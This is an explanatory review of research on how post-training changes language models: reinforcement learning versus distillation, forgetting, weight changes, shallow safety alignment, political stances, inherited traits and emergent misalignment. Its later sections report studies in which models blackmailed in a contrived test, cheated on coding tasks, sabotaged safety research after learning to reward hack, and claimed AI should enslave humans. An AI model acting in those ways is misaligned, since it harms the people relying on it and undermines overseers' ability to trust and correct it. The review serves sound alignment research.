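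After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so the result fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve. But three rounds needed only about 60 teacher solutions, and what the model learned carried over to test problems that the teacher had not solved for it.

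Other researchers have looked for new abilities that come from combining old ones. Yuan and colleagues, whose 2025 study Qu describes, first trained models to compute functions such as f(x) and g(x), but never f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and this skill transferred to new settings. Most skills are combinations of simpler ones, so if this result holds for natural tasks, a model that can already differentiate, factor and check its work could learn to prove things it never could before.

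Earlier training may also affect the outcome of reinforcement learning. Qu, Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to early pretraining checkpoints could improve both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k. When instruction finetuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly narrowed the model's range of answers. However, Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments, and saw pass@k fall. Their models had gone through far more pretraining, so they probably had more rare correct answers to lose.

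### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu try to settle the dispute by defining its terms. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. The practical limits matter because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so almost any answer is possible in principle. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more common, and creation if it enlarges the set.

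| The behaviour before training | What it takes to make it reliable | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Examples or preferences that favour it | Elicitation |
| Rare, but present in many samples | A check that picks out the successes | Elicitation |
| Only reachable through a series of unlikely steps | Search, credit for steps, tools or interaction | Creation |
| Out of reach | New information, such as more pretraining | Creation |

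The choice between finetuning and reinforcement learning doesn't determine whether training adds abilities or brings out existing ones. Finetuning on solutions from a stronger model or a long search can add abilities, while reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty mostly brings out existing ones. Li and Liu therefore object to comparing reinforcement learning with finetuning on ordinary examples. A fairer comparison is with finetuning on the base model's own successful answers, selected with the same check used in reinforcement learning. If the two methods do equally well, the check helped by selecting answers.

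They accept that reinforcement learning can discover strategies that no person demonstrated, but they attribute this to the search, tools or interaction that accompany the training. Their position is hard to refute because reinforcement learning always involves a form of search, sampling many answers and keeping the good ones, so they could attribute any clear case of discovery to that search.

Whether a change counts as creation or elicitation also depends on the budget of attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to one in two. Someone who allows 256 attempts would probably have seen no success before training and would call the change creation. With 100,000 attempts, the same change counts as elicitation. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support depends on the budget, so claims about creation mean little without a stated budget.

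On long tasks, the difference between adding an ability and bringing one out can disappear. The software engineering tasks mentioned earlier took a median of 249 turns. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a task of 249 steps about once in 350,000 attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed 78 percent of the time. This calculation is crude because real agents can notice and repair mistakes. Each step was easy for the agent from the start, so training only brought out what it could already do. But the agent can now complete a task that it could not have completed before in any reasonable number of attempts.

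### Whole solutions and their parts

Qu argues that the answer depends on the model and the task. Her framework uses two measurements taken before training. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples. Primitive coverage is how well the model performs each component skill when told which one to use.

If the model does well on both the full task and tests of its component skills, reinforcement learning should mainly make its successes more reliable. If it has the component skills but almost never completes a solution, it needs help combining them, for example from worked solutions or credit for intermediate steps. If it lacks the skills as well, it needs more finetuning or midtraining first. If it solves the task but fails the tests of component skills, the measurement may be faulty, or the model may be using a different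 method from the one the researcher had in mind.

Qu's synthetic task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 41735 gives 17354, and applying G to that gives 47354. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right.

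The models below had all learned both operations separately, with near-perfect accuracy. Some then received 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. Each model then went through the same 150 updates of GRPO:

| Model | Combined examples | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
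| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |

Without combined examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing, but Gemma did learn. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

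When reinforcement learning began after 100 combined examples, it raised Qwen3's pass@64 on unseen problems by 30 points, the kind of expansion that Yue and colleagues did not find. After 300 examples, the model could already solve most problems in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1. The same algorithm on the same task can therefore appear to add an ability or to bring out an existing one, depending on what the model can already do. This probably explains part of the disagreement, since popular mathematics benchmarks are close to what well-trained base models can already solve.

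The results give less support to measuring component skills. Another set of models first learned F alone, then saw G only in 300 combined examples. They scored close to zero when asked to perform G alone, yet reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 on whole problems from under 1 percent to 17–40 percent. They had learned to use G in context, which testing G separately didn't detect. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't.

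The experiments are also very small, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and one artificial task that divides neatly into two known operations. In real mathematics, different solutions to a problem can use different skills. Qu also has no principled way yet to set the threshold between high and low support.

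## What post-training changes inside the network and how durable it is

Reinforcement learning can turn a base model into a strong reasoner while leaving most of its stored weights unchanged. Researchers first saw this as a possible reason why reinforcement learning seemed to damage a model's other abilities less than supervised finetuning did. Later work found that much of the apparent lack of change was due to rounding. Forgetting now seems to depend on the answers a model trains on and on training settings such as the learning rate.

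### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, to within 0.00001, while supervised finetuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 86 percent of the base model's weights were unchanged after about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

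The weights that changed were spread over nearly every layer. To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, the researchers recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the run from the start, training only those. With DPO, the second model averaged 41.9 on a set of tests, compared with 40.3 for the first, and 94 percent of the two models' weights matched. This method saves little computation on a first run, because the weights to train can't be identified until that run is over.

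Mukherjee and colleagues suspected that how many weights stay unchanged depends mainly on the training data, since a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Finetuning a model on its own correct answers left about 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference to these percentages.

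### The role of rounding

Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. An update changes a weight stored in this format only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a typical step of reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value of this weight. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small updates add up.

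Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but after rounding, about 99 percent had the same value as before. Supervised finetuning typically takes larger steps, so more of its changes survive rounding. Because so few values change, developers training on many machines can send only the changed ones, which for a 7-billion-parameter model means about 140 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes.

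*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its reinforcement learning with 32-bit numbers. The model performed just as well, and no weights stayed unchanged.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a fixed cutoff of 0.00001 can miscount changed weights, because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. Using a cutoff that scales with each weight, the paper found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised finetuning. The difference between the two methods therefore holds for weights as developers store them, though it is somewhat smaller than the first count suggested.

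Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. When they compared pairs of runs in one layer, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, versus 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. This suggests that the starting model influences which weights visibly change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes from two such runs point in nearly unrelated directions. Both findings can be true because two runs can change the same weights by different amounts or with opposite signs.

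### Why reinforcement learning seemed to forget less

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, varying the settings. They used supervised finetuning for some copies and reinforcement learning (GRPO with no KL penalty) for others, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Scores on unrelated tests hardly moved as the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised finetuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

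The researchers' explanation is that many policies can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 40 percent of the time, correctly in another style 10 percent of the time, and wrongly the rest of the time. In the idealised case they analyse, rewarding correct answers keeps the 4-to-1 ratio, so the model ends at 80 and 20 percent. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log 2, or 0.69. Finetuning on examples that all use the second style also makes the model always correct, but it now uses only that style, and its divergence is larger, at log 10, or 2.30.

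The researchers tested this with a small image network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even digit was an acceptable label for an even one. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing images, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would minimize the divergence, and finetuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, at least in the small network, the choice of answers affects forgetting more than the choice of algorithm.

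In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They too attribute it to training on the model's own current answers. Turning off the KL penalty usually made little difference. Models also forgot much less under supervised finetuning when they wrote a fresh set of training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

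One of their results fits the KL explanation poorly. Finetuning on correct answers from the starting model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, even though, by the argument above, those answers should define the closest policy that always succeeds. Perhaps the model overfits to the particular answers in a fixed dataset instead of learning the distribution they came from.

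### The dispute over supervised finetuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that the earlier comparisons made supervised finetuning look worse than it has to be. Developers usually choose settings that give the best score on the new task. In one of the tool-use experiments, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on a broad set of older abilities.

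They then compared supervised finetuning with self-distillation finetuning (SDFT), in which the model writes its own answer and a copy of it that can see the example answer supplies the target probabilities. They chose the settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the change in older abilities:

| New task | Method | Gain on the new task (points) | Loss on older abilities (points) |
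|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Supervised finetuning | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry questions | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised finetuning | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | Supervised finetuning | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam questions | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods are close on the first two tasks, but SDFT is clearly better on the third and tolerates a wider range of learning rates. So training on the model's own answers still has an advantage, but much of the damage in earlier experiments came from the training settings. Most of these comparisons are with SDFT, and Joshi and colleagues leave open how reinforcement learning would compare after similar tuning. In the one case where they ran GRPO, supervised finetuning matched its gain with essentially no forgetting.

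Finetuning at a lower learning rate can cause more forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes finetuning Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass over reasoning examples. The model's score on IFEval, which tests whether it follows exact instructions, fell from 64.2 to 54.3 percent at the higher learning rate and to 40.5 percent at one-fifth of that rate. A second pass at the lower rate barely helped. Forgetting also depends on the source of the examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on answers written by a larger Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own answers were presumably more like the larger model's.

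Models can also forget earlier tasks during reinforcement learning. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in a row, from medical questions to navigation. Performance on the earlier tasks dropped substantially, and adding GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning without preventing the loss. The penalty compares the old and new policies on requests from the current task, while forgetting happens on requests from earlier ones. Luo and colleagues prove that a small divergence between the policies on earlier requests guarantees a small loss of performance on those requests, but a small divergence on current requests guarantees this only if the two kinds of request are similar.

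This may be why KL on the new task predicts forgetting in some experiments but not in others. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), models trained on one dataset forgot more if they had diverged more on the training data. With a second dataset, the relationship was often reversed, although each correlation came from only six models.

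These experiments all train a model on something narrow. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) instead studied almost 30 cases of training as developers do it in practice. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in an average score. They also corrected for chance, since two models guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would show such a loss on 25 percent of them.

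Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. The largest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics and logic improved substantially. Reasoning training caused similar amounts of forgetting whether it used reinforcement learning or supervised finetuning. This suggests that the choice between the two methods matters less in a full post-training recipe with varied data, but it doesn't refute the controlled experiments, because the published models differed in many other ways.

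A model that answers a question wrongly after training may still have the knowledge. Joshi and colleagues found that scores fell much more on tests where the model had to write something, such as code, than on multiple-choice tests.

### Adding the change to another model

Post-training can also be treated as a separate adjustment to a base model's probabilities. In the rule from Li and Liu for any two answers, the term that the reward adds to the log-odds doesn't depend on the reference model. If a small model has been through post-training, the change in its log-probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward, and software can add that change to the predictions of a much larger base model:

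log p_combined(token) = log p_large base(token) + [ log p_small post-trained(token) − log p_small base(token) ] − log Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call this emulated finetuning in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Proxy tuning, from *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* by Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), uses the same arithmetic.

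Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. The example below uses invented probabilities at two points in the reply and allows only two candidates at each:

| Candidate token | Large base model | Small base model | Small post-trained model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The", which begins an answer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| "Which", which begins another quiz question | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
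| "Canberra", after "The capital is" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| "Sydney", after "The capital is" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

At the first point, post-training made "The" 4.5 times as probable in the small model and "Which" one eighth as probable. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these factors gives 1.35 and 0.0875, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.94 and 0.06. At the second point, post-training barely changed the small model's preference, so the large model's knowledge determines the answer. The small post-trained model on its own would probably have output "Sydney".

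The published results fit this division. Mitchell and colleagues varied the scale of pretraining and finetuning separately and found that a larger pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy, while larger-scale finetuning mostly improved helpfulness. Liu, Han and colleagues took the change that finetuning made to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and applied it to the 70-billion-parameter base model. This closed 88 percent of the gap between the large base model and Meta's chat version across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

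The method requires running three models for every token, and they have to share a vocabulary. It also assumes that the small model's adjustment suits the large one. That is plausible for tone and format, but a small model that can't follow a difficult proof won't produce a useful adjustment partway through it.

### Changes in internal features

A model can stop showing a behaviour without losing the parts of the network that produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) located parts of GPT-2 that promote toxic words, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. Those parts hardly changed, but small changes spread over many layers shifted the model's internal activity so that it triggered them less often. GPT-2 is small and old, so this result doesn't show that preference training always works this way.

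In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model before and after finetuning on four separate tasks. The model had already been instruction-finetuned, so the study measures the effect of further training. Chopra recorded activity in three of the model's 26 layers and calculated the cosine similarity between the patterns before and after finetuning, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. The similarity stayed at 0.96 or higher throughout.

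Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as computer code or legal disclaimers. The similarity was much lower when measured in features, especially in the last of the three layers. After the model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity was 0.87 in the early layer and 0.56 in the late one.

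The contrast is less surprising given that two patterns of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28 percent of that length. A feature that switches on only above a threshold can also turn a small difference into a large one.

Chopra also reports that the training disturbed unrelated features. In the sentence task, features for code made up 40 percent of those affected in the late layer, but that is only four features out of ten. The evidence that safety training mainly affects early layers is also weak. Chopra counts 30 affected features in the early layer and 10 in the late layer, but the analysis listed ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts mostly reflect three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

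*The Assistant Axis* found the direction for the assistant persona by recording the internal activity of several post-trained models as they played a wide range of characters. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Pushing a model's activity towards the assistant end of this direction made the model more reliably helpful and harmless. Pushing it the other way made the model more willing to identify as something else, and strong pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

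Some conversations moved models away from the assistant end without any such intervention, particularly when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. Keeping the activity within its usual range along the axis reduced this drift. Post-training therefore seems to move a model to a particular place among the characters it can play, but not to fix it there.

### Safety behaviour in the first few tokens

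*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared post-trained models with their base models on answers to harmful requests. The two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Base models were also far more likely to refuse when their answers were started for them with the first words of a refusal. Much of the safety training had apparently taught the models how to begin their answers. This fits the earlier finding that post-trained and base models' predictions grow more alike further into an answer.

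Learning to open with a refusal is an efficient way to fit the training data, because almost everything that follows a refusal is harmless. But the model then gets little practice at correcting an answer that has started badly. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which the answer starts badly and then recovers, which extended the effect of safety training deeper into the answer and made the models more robust. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, before long written reasoning became common. A model that reasons first has more opportunity to reconsider, so the result may apply less well to current models.

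### Further training

Developers and their customers often train a model further after it has become an assistant. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that during such training, models tended to drift back towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining, a tendency it calls elasticity. The behaviour added by post-training weakened quickly at first, then more slowly as the model neared its pretrained behaviour. Larger models and models with more pretraining data reverted more readily.

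Their theoretical explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, and predicts that further training will reduce the model's fit to small datasets more than to large ones. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so the model should lose what it learned in post-training first. The proof relies on simplified assumptions about training, and the effect it predicts is hard to distinguish from ordinary forgetting. To show that a model is returning to its pretraining distribution, researchers have to show that the trained behaviour has faded and also compare the model with the base model.

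*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that further finetuning, even on benign examples, could erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. A developer who checked only standard ability scores would miss the loss. The behaviour lasted better when the developers had taught it through midtraining, or had mixed in harmless answers written by the model itself, than when they had used alignment finetuning alone.

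The settings of the later training also matter. Joshi and colleagues finetuned a model on chemistry questions and then on tool use. With aggressive settings in the second stage, the model reached 64 percent on tool use but lost much of the chemistry it had just learned. It kept the chemistry and still learned tool use when they used a lower learning rate and smaller batches. They also tested a wider set of older abilities, including refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around refusals, so a developer adapting a model to a new task can include safety tests when choosing the learning rate. In their experiments, checking just three abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and refusals) led to the same choice of settings as checking all nine.

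## How post-training shapes an assistant's values and character

Many requests have no single correct answer. An assistant may have to decide how to discuss immigration, whether to admit a mistake, or whether to keep a promise that conflicts with a task. Developers can't write an example for every such situation, so they rely on tendencies that carry over from the cases they do train on. To change those tendencies, they need to know which stage of training produces them and how much training on some cases affects behavior in others.

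### Where political stances come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that models took on contested topics during post-training. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had each model answer every question five times at each of many points in training. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers treated the average of these probabilities as the model's value on that topic. Two of them checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

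In one study, researchers finetuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on either Alpaca's data or WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of this change came in the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca's data left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. The datasets leaned the same way as the models, with 72 percent of the sampled WildChat answers neutral and 67 percent of the sampled Alpaca answers supportive. Neither dataset is mainly meant to teach political positions, so the models probably picked up these stances as a side effect of learning to follow instructions.

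Bhatia and colleagues then trained models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They report little or no change in the models' values. They attribute this to the datasets, where the chosen and rejected answers mostly differ in length, tone and style but take similar positions, so comparing them does little to teach a model to prefer one side.

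To test this explanation, they had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and labeled one side as preferred throughout. The table gives the change in the share of supportive answers on immigration for the smallest Llama model:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained to prefer supportive answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 points | 0 |
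| DPO | +2 points | +53 points |
| SimPO | +18 points | +15 points |

With the wider gap in values, DPO strongly shifted the model's stances. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which the finetuned model had rarely expressed. PPO had almost no effect in either direction. They attribute this to the KL penalty, and PPO did change the model's stances more when they weakened the penalty. A lack of supportive answers to reinforce can't explain PPO's weak effect, because the model already wrote many.

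The first column suggests that "little or no change" is too strong. SimPO's 18-point change on immigration is larger than the 15-point change from finetuning on Alpaca's data, and SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points. There is good evidence that finetuning data sets a model's initial stances, but ordinary preference data can still move them noticeably with some algorithms. The study starts from the base model, so it doesn't show how much of a stance came from pretraining.

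### Gemini with and without its later training

A similar result holds for safety behaviour in much larger models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only Gemini's usual instruction finetuning after pretraining. The production models had also been through reinforcement learning and any other later stages.

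The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- choices in ethical dilemmas, and how often the model seemed to realise that it was in a test
- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that only looked harmful
- cheating when asked to speed up a program timed by a script that the model could not edit
- responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

The finetuned and production models behaved very similarly in these tests. The researchers had not expected this, and they now plan to focus on finetuning when they try to improve Gemini's behaviour. They caution that the finding may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

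Other models wrote at least some of the finetuning answers, and those models may have been through reinforcement learning. Finetuning could then pass on a tendency that reinforcement learning produced in an earlier generation. In that case, comparing the current model before and after reinforcement learning would show that this stage added little, even though reinforcement learning in the earlier generation was the original source of the behaviour.

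### Traits inherited from a teacher

If finetuning answers carry an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to find the answers that show it and delete them. A follow-up from Google DeepMind reports that this often works surprisingly badly. It examines three traits that Gemini 3 Flash showed after finetuning:

- doubt that the current year is really 2026, when summarising documents with that date
- blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario
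- negative emotion after a user repeatedly says that its answers are wrong

The researchers finetuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's finetuning data, keeping the prompts fixed and varying which model, the teacher, had written the answers. Blackmail and doubt about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not with the original Olmo answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. With answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the results also broadly followed the teacher's own behaviour. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

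They then looked for the examples responsible for the doubt about the date. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, the Gemini answer or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. Changing only these cases gave a striking result:

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
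| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |

Deleting an example removes one source of the trait but doesn't teach the model what to do instead. When the trained model later processes a document from 2026, it generalises from the remaining Gemini answers, which apparently still suggest doubt. Olmo's answers give the model an alternative to imitate. A developer who wants to remove a trait may therefore do better to replace the suspect answers than to filter them out.

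Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 cases in which either model played a role. The researchers think the student picked up Gemini's readiness to play roles and treated the test as another role. But many other small sets of Gemini answers also increased blackmail, including answers to 89 safety prompts that at least one of the models had refused. Olmo's own low blackmail rate is weak evidence of good values, because Olmo almost never recognised the opportunity.

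Traits can also pass through data that has no visible connection with them, which is called subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) planted a trait in a model by training it on text about owls. The next model trained on numbers generated by the first, and the process continued for ten generations. The trait appeared in 56 percent of test responses in the first generation and 21 percent in the tenth, compared with none of 300 responses from the base model. Measurements of internal activity fell less, to about 47–58 percent of the original teacher's level by the tenth generation. Testing only a model's responses could therefore underestimate how much of a trait remains.

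Subliminal learning normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the results for dates and blackmail. There are two more ordinary explanations. The remaining answers may contain mild, hard-to-detect versions of the trait, or they may imply a general character that would also have the trait. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

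### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers.

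The researchers repeated the training with requests that gave a legitimate reason for insecure code, such as a computer security class. The broad misalignment disappeared, even though the training answers still contained insecure code. The code itself seems to have mattered less than what it implied about the assistant, since writing a security hole is helpful when a teacher asks for one but not when it is hidden in a beginner's program.

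Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without deliberately harmful examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through specially written training documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on such tasks. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved on unrelated tests and sabotaged safety research. Outsiders could not check this directly because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights or the details of its training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated both versions of the experiment outside Anthropic and reproduced some of the effect.

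### The persona selection model

One explanation for these results is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2026. A base model can continue text as many different characters. According to this account, post-training works like an inference about which character the assistant is, and each training answer counts as evidence. In the form of Bayes' rule:

P(persona | answers) ∝ P(persona) × P(answers | persona)

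Suppose only three personas are possible, and the training data contains insecure code with no warning. With invented numbers, a helpful expert would write such an answer 1 percent of the time, a careless programmer 50 percent and a malicious one 80 percent:

| Persona | Before training | After one answer | After two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 98% | 46% | 1% |
| Careless programmer | 1.5% | 35% | 53% |
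| Malicious programmer | 0.5% | 19% | 45% |

The malicious programmer would also give harmful advice on other subjects, so the misbehaviour spreads. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, the expert would write it too, so the answer is little evidence against the expert and the probabilities barely change. This matches what Betley and colleagues found.

Some evidence from inside the network supports this account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active after training on bad examples. Increasing its activity made a model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. The direction for the assistant persona found in *The Assistant Axis* also suggests that models' representations of characters affect their behaviour.

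Developers can also limit the damage from reinforcement learning by changing what an answer implies about the assistant. In a technique called inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so taking it no longer implies dishonesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which this partly reduced the spread of misbehaviour, though it could still generalise in unwanted ways.

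But exact Bayesian updating would make a model almost certain of one persona long before it had seen 6,000 examples, and the finetuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about a fifth of the questions. Gradient descent evidently does not follow exact Bayesian updating. If the student in the Gemini experiments had simply inferred that it was "Gemini", its three traits should have risen and fallen together. Instead, emotion depended on the prompts, doubt about the date was weaker in the student than in the teacher, and blackmail was stronger. When the researchers randomly mixed Gemini and Olmo answers, doubt about the date rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. They consider this mild evidence for persona selection, but many other explanations also predict it.

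Predicting the spread in advance is a stricter test. A research group trained models to show more or less of 24 tendencies and measured how each change affected the others. It then invited outsiders to submit theories, which software turned into predictions. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports that the 16 entries had rank correlations with the results of between 0.19 and 0.36, where 0 means no information and about 0.85 was the highest possible score. The order of the entries depends on how the organisers count blank predictions. Under the rule they originally intended, an entry based on human psychology came first with 0.30, which fits the idea that models generalise as a human character would, but even that entry missed most of the pattern. The persona selection model helps explain why the effects of training spread, but developers can't yet use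 it to predict where.

### Training good traits

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers tested whether good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve fields, from medicine to engineering. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier really exists, and the assistant should withdraw the claim. Each conversation had its own rubric for scoring answers.

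The researchers replaced 5 percent of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the ordinary mix alone, using the same amount of compute. The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

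Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model for which the 5 percent of training data came only from health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 tests, including some far removed from health. On impossible coding tasks, which can be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its gain of 3.7 points on one general test of misalignment was not significant.

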